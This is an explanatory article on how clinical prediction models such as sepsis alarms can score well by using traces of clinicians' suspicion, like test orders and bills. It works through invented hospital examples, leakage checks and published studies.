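# Prediction models that learn from what experts did in anticipation of the outcome

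## What is in the record when an expert has already foreseen the outcome

A clinical prediction model is a statistical program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the likelihood of an outcome such as death or sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Researchers fit these models to the records of past patients. Those records contain measurements of patients' bodies, but also traces of what doctors and nurses did, often because they already expected the outcome that the model should predict. This makes the models' accuracy hard to interpret, because a model can predict well by using early signs of illness or by using the reactions of people who noticed those signs first.

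In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is in her second night after bowel surgery. At 02:00 a nurse's routine observations show a temperature of 37.8 °C, a pulse of 96 and normal blood pressure. These readings would not alarm anyone on a surgical ward. But the doctor on call stops at her bed, finds her less clear-headed than she was in the evening and is concerned by the colour of her skin. At 02:30 the doctor orders a blood culture, a test in which the laboratory incubates a blood sample to see whether bacteria grow. The result will take about a day. At 03:00 the hospital's sepsis model raises its estimate of her risk from 4% to 19%. The order is the only new entry in her data since the model's previous run at 02:15.

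The higher estimate is sensible, because past patients who had a blood culture ordered at 2:30 in the morning probably did develop sepsis more often. But the estimate rose only after a doctor had become concerned, and it would have stayed at 4% if nobody had stopped at the bed. Something like this seems to happen in practice. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a commercial sepsis model from the records company Epic did no better than chance on data from before patients received tests or treatment.

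### Records, models and scores

An electronic health record is the hospital's working file on a patient. It holds age and sex, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory orders and results, prescriptions, devices such as catheters, transfers between wards, and doctors' and nurses' notes. Staff type in some of this and machines supply the rest. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, warn model builders that the record will not match the patient's "true state". Nobody can measure everything all the time, and the tests staff order depend on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. Nurses and doctors may also know a little more than they enter, such as the colour of a patient's skin.

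Some parts of the record contain no measurements. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the first-day bill of a patient with a heart attack. It lists an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray, two blood cultures, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), a lactate test, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and the antibiotic moxifloxacin. The bill gives no test results, but a reader with a little medical knowledge could guess from it that the doctors suspected a heart problem and had not ruled out an infection.

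To build a model from records, a researcher has to define the inputs, the label and the prediction time. The inputs are the facts the model receives. The label is what it should learn to predict, for example "sepsis within 24 hours, yes or no". The prediction time is when the model is asked for a score, and the inputs may include only what is visible then. Albu and colleagues describe how this works in a hospital. A new laboratory result or a fixed schedule triggers the request, the record system sends the patient's data to the model, and the score comes back as an alert or a flag in the chart. To train the model, researchers have to reconstruct the prediction time for every past patient and take the label from what happened afterwards.

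The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, if two patients who developed sepsis scored 0.8 and 0.4, and three who did not develop it scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient. The septic patient has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

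A ward also needs a threshold above which the alarm goes off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 130 patients, including 40 of those 50. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the alarm catches, is 40/50, or 80%. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are for patients who have or develop the outcome, is 40/130, or about 31%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 10 in 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the alarm went off at the same rates for patients who do and don't develop it, it would catch 8 of the 10 and go off for about 94 others, so positive predictive value would fall to about 8%.

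These figures all measure whether the right patients got high scores, regardless of why. A rule that gave a high score to anyone with a blood culture order might do quite well on all of them.

### From the patient to the doctor's belief and back

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe hospital care as a cycle. When the patient's physiology reaches a state that calls for examination, the clinician examines the patient and updates their beliefs about what may happen. Those beliefs guide the clinician's actions, including decisions to do nothing, and the actions affect the patient's physiology, which starts the cycle again. In the invented case, the woman's failing circulation changed her skin, which worried the doctor and led to an order. If the doctor also starts antibiotics, her infection may take a different course. Each cycle changes both the patient and the record, but the doctor may never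 write down the belief that connects them.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues use this cycle to divide the record into two kinds of data. Clinician-initiated data are entries that result from a clinician's specific actions, inactions or insights: test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals, consultations and procedure orders that are not routine for that group of patients. Everything else, meaning routine orders and direct measurements of the body, is non-clinician-initiated. For example, a blood test that every patient on the ward gets at six in the morning is non-clinician-initiated, but the same test is clinician-initiated if someone examined the patient and chose to order it at half past two.

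A test order and its result can therefore be classified differently. Ordering a non-routine test is clinician-initiated, while the result, by their definition, is always part of the patient's state. The woman's blood culture order records a clinician's suspicion, while any bacteria that grow from the sample are a fact about her blood.

The division is less clear in practice. Whether an order counts as routine depends on local habit, and the billing data that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used don't show which individual orders were routine. Test results describe the patient, but many are in the record only because someone was worried. Statisticians call this informative missingness, meaning that whether a measurement was taken is itself information about the patient. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, give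 the example of troponin, which doctors commonly measure only when they think a heart attack is probable. If a modeller treats the missing troponin values as random gaps, the model will likely predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that measures troponin more regularly. So even if every order were deleted from the inputs, the remaining results would still reflect a good deal of what the doctors suspected.

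### How foresight gets into a model

An expert's foresight can affect a prediction model in three ways. The expert's action can be an input that reveals the forecast. It can also be a treatment that changes the outcome, and the expert's judgement can help define or date the label.

The woman's blood culture order has no effect on her body, but it is evidence the model can use that someone competent is worried about what will happen to her. This kind of signal can be very strong. In a study of 42.9 million admissions, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used little more than first-day bills and came close to the accuracy of models with full records. They also describe how the signal can mislead. If a doctor suspects a condition with a poor prognosis, orders a test, and drops the idea when the result is normal, the model may still give a high risk because the order remains among its inputs. A clinician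 who trusts that score might then look for a danger that the test has made unlikely.

Treatment works differently, because it changes what happens to the patient. Suppose that 100 past patients had the same observations as the woman, that doctors treated 90 of them early, and that sepsis followed in 5% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated ones. A model without information about treatment learns the average:

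0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

That forecast is correct for a hospital that keeps treating nine in ten such patients, but far too low for a patient who goes untreated. The size of the error is hard to work out from the records, because doctors had reasons for leaving those ten patients untreated, and the other ninety might have fared better or worse than those ten if they had gone untreated too. Where treatment is good enough, a dangerous condition can even look protective, as in Ghassemi and colleagues' example of pneumonia patients with asthma, who died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively.

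Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. A patient's illness generally doesn't depend on what the doctor believes, but the patient's outcome does, so every prognosis assumes some standard of care, whether or not anyone states it.

Judgement can also enter through the label. The onset of sepsis can't be observed directly, so the time of the first antibiotic dose is a convenient substitute. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, list this among the targets that involve clinical judgement. With such a label, a model that uses the doctor's 02:30 order to predict the same doctor's antibiotic an hour later is predicting the later part of a decision from the earlier part.

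Labels also depend on which patients staff checked for a condition. Albu and colleagues give the example of delirium, which staff on some wards may assess consistently only after surgery, so an unassessed patient can look the same in the record as one without delirium. Ghassemi and colleagues note that a diagnostic code for pneumonia may mean only that someone checked the patient for it. Removing doctors' orders from the model's inputs does not correct these labels.

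### Why an ordinary leakage check passes

Modellers already have ways of catching a related error, temporal leakage, which is the use of information that did not yet exist, or was not yet visible, at the prediction time. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, show how much it can inflate results. They predicted death in hospital for 180,640 patients using only the diagnostic codes from the same stay, which coders finalise after discharge. Their three models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. Of 92 published models that predicted events within a single stay from the same family of public datasets, 37 used diagnostic codes from that stay, although the datasets' documentation warns against it.

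The remedy that Ramadan and colleagues recommend is to go by the time at which the record system stored each entry, and to discard whatever arrived after the prediction time. For the woman's 03:00 score, with a few later events filled in, the check comes out like this:

| Entry | Time of storage | Visible at 03:00? | Why the entry exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine temperature and pulse | 02:00 | Yes | Ward routine |
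| Blood culture order | 02:30 | Yes | The doctor's worry |
| First antibiotic dose | 03:40 | No | The doctor's worry |
| Bacteria in the culture | The next evening | No | The doctor's order, though the finding itself is patient state |
| Discharge code for sepsis | After she goes home | No | A coder's reading of the notes |

The check removes the last three entries and correctly keeps the order, which was already in the record at 03:00. Yang and colleagues' central argument is that correct timing is necessary but doesn't show that a model is fit for use before clinicians have recognised a problem. Treatment effects and judgement in the label can remain just as easily when the timestamps are correct.

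The gap also shows up in measures of how early an alarm is. If the model's alarm goes off at 03:00 and the dataset dates her sepsis from the antibiotic at 03:40, the model is credited with 40 minutes' warning. A fairer comparison needs a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands for the time by which clinicians suspected the problem. If the culture order serves as the proxy, the alarm came 30 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a doctor's concern perfectly separates the patients who will have the event from those who won't, and the model's alerts simply reflect the resulting orders. The model has an AUROC of 1 and can alert arbitrarily long before the recorded event, without any temporal leakage, yet every alert comes after the doctor's concern. Real proxies are less exact, because a protocol may trigger a blood culture when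 no one suspects a problem, and a doctor may worry for an hour before ordering one.

### Whether to call it label leakage

Authors disagree about what to call a model's use of a visible order or treatment. Ramadan and colleagues use "temporal label leakage" to mean a model's use of inputs before they are available, which excludes the blood culture order. Yang and colleagues also exclude the order from leakage and classify it separately, as dependence on existing clinical judgement.

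Others define leakage more broadly. Ghassemi and colleagues include cases where a model predicts death because staff have just switched off the ventilator, or predicts a final diagnosis from clinicians' initial hypotheses. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, question the use of blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure, since the prediction is trivial if the prescription is already known when the model runs. (They reserve "temporal leakage" for test data that are older than the training data.) Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, apply the broader definition to a telephone survey of 442,067 Americans. They removed two answers, about an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and about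 a chest scan, from models that identify people who have had a heart attack. The AUROC of all ten models fell by about 0.05, from roughly 0.89 to 0.84. Some of that loss may have been legitimate predictive information, since people can learn that they have heart disease years before a heart attack.

Whether a model should use the blood culture order depends on what the model is for, but the word "leakage" implies a mistake. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) accordingly refers to appropriate as well as inappropriate label leakage. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, list information about treatment, such as the start of antibiotics for sepsis, among the subtler leaks. But they object to calling it cheating when a model exploits patterns in how care proceeds, because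 human experts do the same, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why. That defence is fair for a model used, as a radiologist is, after somebody has already asked a question about the patient. It is much weaker for a sepsis alarm that a hospital buys to catch the patients nobody has asked about.

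## How an order can carry a doctor's forecast into a model

A blood culture order helps a sepsis model only if doctors tend to worry about the patients who turn out to have sepsis and tend to order the test when they worry. In a mathematical appendix, Yang and colleagues work out how much such an order can improve a model's predictions, and when the resulting score adds nothing to what the doctor already believed.

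### From concern to order

Let W be the outcome, which is 1 if the patient will develop sepsis and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the doctor is concerned and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the doctor places the order and 0 otherwise. V is everything else the model receives, such as age and vital signs. The model receives A and V but not B, which is unrecorded.

The central assumption is that A depends on W only through B and V. Take a group of patients with the same recorded inputs, all of whom worry their doctor. Those who will develop sepsis must be no more likely to get an order than those who won't. Four probabilities then describe the process, each for patients with the same V:

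- b₁ is the chance of concern about a patient who will develop sepsis, and b₀ is the chance of concern about one who won't.
- q₁ is the chance of an order when the doctor is concerned, and q₀ is the chance of an order when the doctor isn't.

Orders can follow concern or come about without it, so the share of future sepsis patients who have one is q₁b₁ + q₀(1 − b₁), or q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)b₁. The share for everyone else is the same with b₀ in place of b₁. Subtracting gives

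P(A=1 | W=1, V) − P(A=1 | W=0, V) = (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀)

The left side is how much more common orders are among patients who will develop sepsis than among those who won't. On the right, b₁ − b₀ measures how well a doctor's concern predicts the outcome, and q₁ − q₀ measures how much concern raises the chance of an order. Because the two are multiplied, the order has no predictive value if either is zero. This happens when an excellent diagnostician orders cultures for everybody, or when a doctor acts on every worry but worries at random. The product can also be negative, when concern makes an order less likely. For example, if doctors stop routine blood tests for patients they expect to die, the absence of an order predicts death.

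The condition "for patients with the same V" matters because an order adds nothing if the doctor's concern comes entirely from vital signs that the model also has. In that case, b₁ = b₀ within each group. The 71-year-old woman's order was informative because the doctor had noticed her confusion and the colour of her skin, and neither was in her data.

For a worked example, imagine a hospital with 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 will develop sepsis. Doctors become concerned about 80% of those 1,000 and about 10% of the other 9,000. They order a blood culture for 90% of the patients who concern them and for 5% of the rest. The model has no input except the order, so V is empty. Then

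P(order | sepsis) = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 73%

P(order | no sepsis) = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 13.5%

Of the 1,000 patients who develop sepsis, 730 (73%) have an order, compared with 1,215 (13.5%) of the 9,000 who don't develop it. The gap is 59.5 percentage points, which matches the formula's 0.85 × 0.70. The risk of sepsis is 37.5% with an order (730/1,945) and 3.4% without one (270/8,055). A yes-or-no input leaves many pairs of patients tied, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is one half plus half the gap, or 0.80. The doctor's own concern has a gap of 70 points and an AUROC of 0.85.

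### How good concern is in practice

The accuracy of those invented doctors is plausible. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, asked emergency physicians in Basel to rate the likelihood of bacterial infection in 444 patients with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. The physicians gave their ratings after a short first look, before any laboratory or imaging results. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, and 0.65 for a standard score based on vital signs.

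The same hospital gave antibiotics within 24 hours to 226 of the 252 patients who had a bacterial infection and to 49 of the other 192, so a model with the prescription as its only input would have an AUROC of about 0.82. Test results came in during those 24 hours and presumably changed some decisions, so these numbers don't cleanly measure how doctors acted on their first impressions.

Nurses' concern seems to be informative as well. In Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), *The fifth vital sign?*, nurses on four wards scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. The scores predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.92 when grouped into three levels, and 0.96 with all five. Nurses called a doctor or other provider in 93% of cases when their worry rose to 2 during a shift, and in 98% when it rose to 4. So they nearly always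 acted on their concern, although the worry score itself stayed out of the medical record. The AUROC probably overstates somewhat how well nurses predict, since a call from a worried nurse is one of the ways a patient reaches intensive care.

Neither study shows whether concern adds any information to V. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested this for emergency doctors deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A common risk score for these patients uses nine items, such as pulse and haemoglobin. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the decisions carried no information beyond the nine items, swapping them would reduce errors about as often as it increased them. Swapping increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2.

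Overall, the doctors still forecast less accurately than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the score's most accurate cut-off. A doctor can therefore be less accurate than a formula and still add information the formula lacks. But nine items is a very small V, and a model with the full record might already have much of the information these doctors used.

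### Why training favours the order

Many prediction models train by minimising log loss. For each patient the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If sepsis occurs, a forecast of 90% costs 0.11 and a forecast of 10% costs 2.30. On average, nobody can do better than to report the true probability given the inputs, and the loss that remains is the uncertainty that those inputs leave. Yang and colleagues use this to show that

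lowest loss with V − lowest loss with V and A = I(W; A | V)

The right side is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about W from learning A when V is already known. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) prove the same identity in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, but use it to choose the measurement most worth taking next.

In the invented hospital, a model that predicts 10% for every patient has a loss of 0.325. Adding the order as an input cuts the loss by 0.078, or about a quarter, to 0.247. If the model could use the doctor's concern itself, the loss would fall by 0.113, so the order carries about 69% of the information in the concern.

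The identity holds whether or not the order came from a worried doctor. A gain of 0.078 counts the same in the training objective whether it comes from a doctor's suspicion or from a new physiological measurement. Any model whose log loss is less than 0.078 above the best possible must be using the order, since a model that ignored it could not get that close. These results apply only to the best possible predictor and to log loss, so a particular training run might miss the signal, and a lower log loss doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC.

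### What the score adds to the doctor's own belief

If A depends on W only through B and V, then the model's score S, which the model computes from V and A, satisfies

I(W; S | V, B) = 0

Someone who already has V and the doctor's belief learns nothing more about the outcome from the score. A full count of the 10,000 patients makes this easier to see:

| Doctor concerned? | Order? | Develop sepsis | Don't | Actual risk | Model's estimate |
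|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 720 | 810 | 47.1% | 37.5% |
| Yes | No | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 3.4% |
| No | Yes | 10 | 405 | 2.4% | 37.5% |
| No | No | 190 | 7,695 | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The actual risk depends on the doctor's concern, not on the order. A patient whose doctor is worried has a 47% risk, and the model's score of 37.5% only roughly reflects that concern. In the second row the score is misleading, because it rates 170 patients as low-risk when their doctors have good reason to worry but haven't ordered anything. A hospital would most like an early alarm to find the 190 septic patients in the last row, but the model gives them the same 3.4% as the 7,695 patients in that row without sepsis.

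Yang and colleagues accept that a score can still be useful if it organises or communicates an existing judgement, for example when a colleague on the next shift doesn't know that anyone was worried. But in that case the AUROC of 0.80 measures how well the computer relays the doctor's opinion.

### Where the assumption fails

Some actions change the outcome. Suppose that doctors start antibiotics along with the blood culture whenever they are concerned, and that this prevents sepsis in half of the 720 patients in the first row who would otherwise have developed it. The risk in that group falls to 360/1,530, or 24%, while patients whose doctors were concerned but didn't order a culture stay at 47%. The order now adds information even when the concern is known, but that information is about the effect of the treatment. A model fitted to these records would predict a risk of 19% for patients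 with an order, instead of 37.5%. The assumption that an order adds nothing beyond the concern is therefore more plausible for tests than for drugs, although doctors often order the two together.

Actions can also carry information about the patient that B and V leave out. B is a yes-or-no measure of concern, but a very worried doctor probably acts faster and more often than a slightly worried one. In Romero-Brufau and colleagues' study, a provider came to the bedside in 29% of cases when the nurse's worry rose to 2 and in 43% when it rose to 4, so a visit is evidence of how worried the nurse was. Defining B as a degree of worry would capture this information, but B would then be even harder to observe.

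An order may not come from anyone's concern. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the doctor's opinion is unrelated to the outcome and a routine process triggers the test in direct response to the patient's condition. The data and the model's scores are identical to those in a hospital where the order reflects a doctor's perfect judgement. So a model's reliance on orders doesn't prove that it uses doctors' judgement, and even the three validation tests they propose cannot always determine where a signal came from. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove related limits on what can be learned from records alone.

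### The same model at other times and in other hospitals

If the invented hospital runs its model on all 10,000 patients at admission, before anyone has ordered anything, the model gives every patient a predicted risk of 3.4%. Because the predictions are identical, the AUROC is 0.5, and they are about a third of the true average risk. The model learned the risk associated with a missing order after doctors have had time to assess the patient, and a missing order at admission doesn't indicate the same risk.

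Suppose a second hospital has equally perceptive doctors but cultures every patient by protocol. The model gives every patient 37.5%, the AUROC is again 0.5, and an alarm threshold of, say, 20% flags all 10,000. In the formula, q₁ and q₀ are both 1, so their difference is zero. Shahin and colleagues make the same general point, that a test every patient gets removes the ordering signal.

Real hospitals fall between these extremes. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a trial protocol, cites a study of patients with severe sepsis in which staff measured lactate on time for 79% in the emergency department, 55% in intensive care and 32% on ordinary wards. If a model learned to rely on prompt lactate tests in the emergency department, those tests would be missing for most septic patients on the wards.

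Rules can also change what a test order means. Since October 2015, a US quality measure has required hospitals to report whether they follow a set of sepsis procedures that includes a lactate test. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied patients with suspected sepsis in 114 hospitals. The share who had a lactate test within a day rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017, though part of the increase came before the rule. Mortality didn't change significantly. As doctors order more of these tests to comply with the rule rather than because they are worried, q₀ moves closer to q₁ and the order should become less informative, though the study didn't measure by how much.

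Yang and colleagues also give exact formulas for how much worse a model performs in a new hospital than the best local model, assuming it gives the correct risks in its original hospital. The extra squared error is the average squared gap between the model's estimate and the local risk for patients with the same inputs. The extra log loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the hospital that cultures everyone, the imported model has a log loss of 0.52. Estimating a 10% risk for every patient would give a log loss of 0.325.

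The risk that an order implies at a given hospital can change within weeks. In June 2024 a shortage of blood culture bottles led a Virginia health system to ask its doctors to order sparingly. Doern, Whitman and colleagues report in *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts* (2025) that daily cultures fell by 35.6%, from about 140 to 90. In the main emergency department, the share of positive cultures rose from 10.2% to 19.5%. A model trained on the earlier orders would probably have underestimated the risk of bloodstream infection in patients who still got a culture. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because doctors also began taking one set of samples instead of two from more patients.

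The model's accuracy also depends on the skill of the people who place the orders. Yang and colleagues imagine two groups of clinicians whose patients have the outcome half the time. One group's concern is right in 90% of cases and the other's in 60%, and both order a test exactly when they are concerned. A model trained on an equal mix of their records learns to predict a 75% chance of the outcome when there is an order and 25% when there isn't. For the better group, the model is 90% accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.1125. For the weaker group, it is 60% accurate and its error is 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everybody. Refitting the model on the weaker group's records would lower the 75% to 60%, but the error would only fall to 0.24, because that group's orders contain little information about the outcome.

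Smaller differences of this kind do exist. In a study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by other nurses. Unlike the bottle shortage, a change in skill may not affect the number of tests. In the two-group example, clinicians order tests for half their patients whatever the mix of staff, so a hospital that monitored only its ordering rate would not notice the model's accuracy falling from 90% towards 60%.

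## Test orders and bills that predict outcomes without any test result

The timing of a hospital patient's blood test often predicts survival better than the result does. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) showed this using the records of 669,452 patients who attended two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. The study covered 272 laboratory tests and measured survival by whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

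Whether a patient had a test helped predict death, even without the result. After adjusting for age, sex and race, Agniel and colleagues found significantly different odds of death among patients who had the test for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). The odds were higher for 211 tests, with some of the strongest associations for blood gas tests. The odds were lower for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests. The two hospitals typically ordered these at routine check-ups, so patients who had one were probably fairly well.

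### The hour of a test against its result

They then compared two kinds of model for each test. One used the result and the laboratory's flag for abnormally high or low values. The other used the hour and weekday of the test and, for patients who'd had the same test before, the time between the two. Both also included age, sex and race. The main comparison covered 210 tests for which they could use consecutive pairs. In 36 of these, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. In the other 174, timing predicted survival better than results did for 118, or 68%. (As a share of all 210 tests, it's 56%.)

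Much of that advantage comes from the gap between tests. Agniel and colleagues found that the gap was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the result and 47 for the hour of day. When they used only one instance of each test, the result was best for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. The gap's predictive value makes sense if doctors mostly repeat a test quickly when they're worried.

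The white blood cell count, a common test for infection and some blood diseases, shows how large the effect can be. Overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But the order reverses, or the difference disappears, when the normal and abnormal results come from different times:

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
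|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain the first row by noting that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. A normal white cell count at 4 am is therefore not reassuring about the patient's overall health. An October 2018 correction to *Biases in electronic health record data* changed only the axis range on the chart of survival by hour, not the percentages.

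It's less clear how much of this is a doctor's foresight. Early-morning tests come disproportionately from inpatients, and some may be part of a ward's routine round, in which case the hour mainly indicates that the patient is in hospital. Accounting for the setting explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. The models were deliberately simple, with only age, sex and race in V (in the previous section's notation), so the results don't show that timing would add much to a full record.

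### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used hospital bills to test how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions alone. The bills covered 42.9 million admissions of more than a day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data had no vital signs, laboratory results or notes.

They built three sets of inputs. The first held demographic details such as age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance. The second added what the hospital knew at admission, such as whether the case was an emergency, where the patient came from and the admitting doctor's specialty. The third added every charge from the first calendar day, which covered only half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. A neural network processed these charges as a sequence of up to 100 events.

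With the charges, the AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a stay of at least a week. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) had reported 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86 using entire records, including notes, for 216,221 admissions at two academic hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared the two sets of results and concluded that models with full records may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders".

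The comparison looks somewhat different with all of Rajkomar and colleagues' results side by side. Each pair of numbers gives the AUROC at their two hospitals:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record, at admission | Full record, after 24 hours | Full record, at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.93 | – |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.77, 0.76 |
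| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.82 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.85 | – |

The 0.77 for readmission comes from predictions made at discharge, when the model had data from the whole stay. At 24 hours, when the available data was closer to what the charges model had, the full record was only 0.02 to 0.03 better. For death, "close" overstates the similarity, because the charges model ranks 11% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 7% for the full record.

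The full-record model also did about as well at admission as the charges model did at the end of the first day, so this level of accuracy doesn't require the first day's orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues likewise found that demographic and admission details provided most of the predictive signal, though some of those details, such as the admitting doctor's specialty, already reflect someone's judgement.

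### Whether the full-record model uses the same signal

The two studies covered different patients. Rajkomar and colleagues included only adults and counted only unplanned readmissions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe no age limit, and if their data include healthy newborns, deaths would be easier to predict. Other differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. It was a single model for 973 hospitals and took less than a day to train, whereas the full-record models were tuned separately for each hospital and used more than 201,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

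A more basic problem is that charges also describe the patient. A charge for insulin usually means the patient has diabetes, and a charge for a ventilator means the patient couldn't breathe adequately without help. Both are clinician-initiated data by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' definition, but any competent doctor would have ordered the same treatment, and the charges might add nothing to a model that already has blood sugar and oxygen readings.

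Two models can have the same AUROC and still use different information. In the previous section's invented hospital, 73% of future sepsis patients and 13.5% of the others had a blood culture order, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose the laboratory also measures a blood marker in every patient, and the marker is high in 73% of future sepsis patients and 13.5% of the others. A model with only the marker would also have an AUROC of 0.80. If doctors order cultures exactly when the marker is high, a model with both inputs stays at 0.80. If the order and the marker are unrelated among patients with the same outcome, the combined model's AUROC is about 0.90. The separate scores are 0.80 in both cases, so only the combined model's score shows how much the signals overlap.

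Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, ran this kind of comparison on 23,426 intensive care patients at another Boston hospital, predicting death within the next 12 hours. The AUROC was 0.85 for a model with measured values and baseline characteristics, 0.76 for one with only the number of measurements and the gaps between them, and 0.86 for one with everything. The difference between 0.85 and 0.86 wasn't statistically significant. So measurement patterns predicted death fairly well on their own but added almost nothing to a model that already had the values.

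This leaves the question open for ordinary wards. Intensive care units measure every patient often, so the pattern of measurements can reflect less of a doctor's worry. The values model may also have had some information about the pattern, because Shi and colleagues replaced missing numbers with the median, and a flexible model can learn that a value exactly at the median probably means nobody took the measurement.

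There is some direct evidence that full-record models use clinicians' actions. Rajkomar and colleagues examined in detail a prediction for a woman with metastatic breast cancer and infected fluid around her lungs. A day after admission, the model estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a conventional warning score. She died ten days after admission. The model gave weight to her antibiotics, a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure ulcers, and the brand name of a small chest tube, but also to the diagnoses in her notes. This is only one patient, and Rajkomar and colleagues had to train separate models on each type of data to make the illustration.

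### Heart attack patients and the proposed baseline

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment on patients with heart attacks, who made up about 0.9% of the admissions. They trained one model on these patients alone and compared it with the general model on heart attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model predicted outcomes better, although it was trained on far less data.

Their explanation is that the same action means different things in different groups. Across a whole hospital, an order for a troponin test distinguishes patients with a suspected heart attack from everyone else. Among patients who have had a heart attack, nearly everyone gets the test, so the informative actions are departures from standard treatment. A general model must infer the diagnosis before it can interpret the rest of the bill.

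This is plausible, but a simpler explanation would also fit the result. Fewer than one in a hundred of the general model's training cases were heart attacks, so it may have fitted that group poorly, and a model that used blood pressure and laboratory values might have the same weakness. The specialised model would also be awkward to use, because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues identified the heart attack patients by a billing category that hospitals assign after the stay. The researchers acknowledge that identifying such groups in advance is a challenge.

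They propose their scores as a baseline. A model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should do better than 0.89, 0.71 and 0.82, and its developers should show that the improvement comes from data that clinicians didn't initiate, such as raw images or continuous monitoring.

The second requirement is more useful. A model that reads doctors' notes could exceed an AUROC of 0.89 by learning more of what the doctors thought. Overall AUROC doesn't measure whether a model finds patients whom nobody was worried about, so a model that does could be valuable even with a lower AUROC. The exact numbers also come from one set of patients, so a developer would need to fit an actions-only model to their own hospital's records and compare against that.

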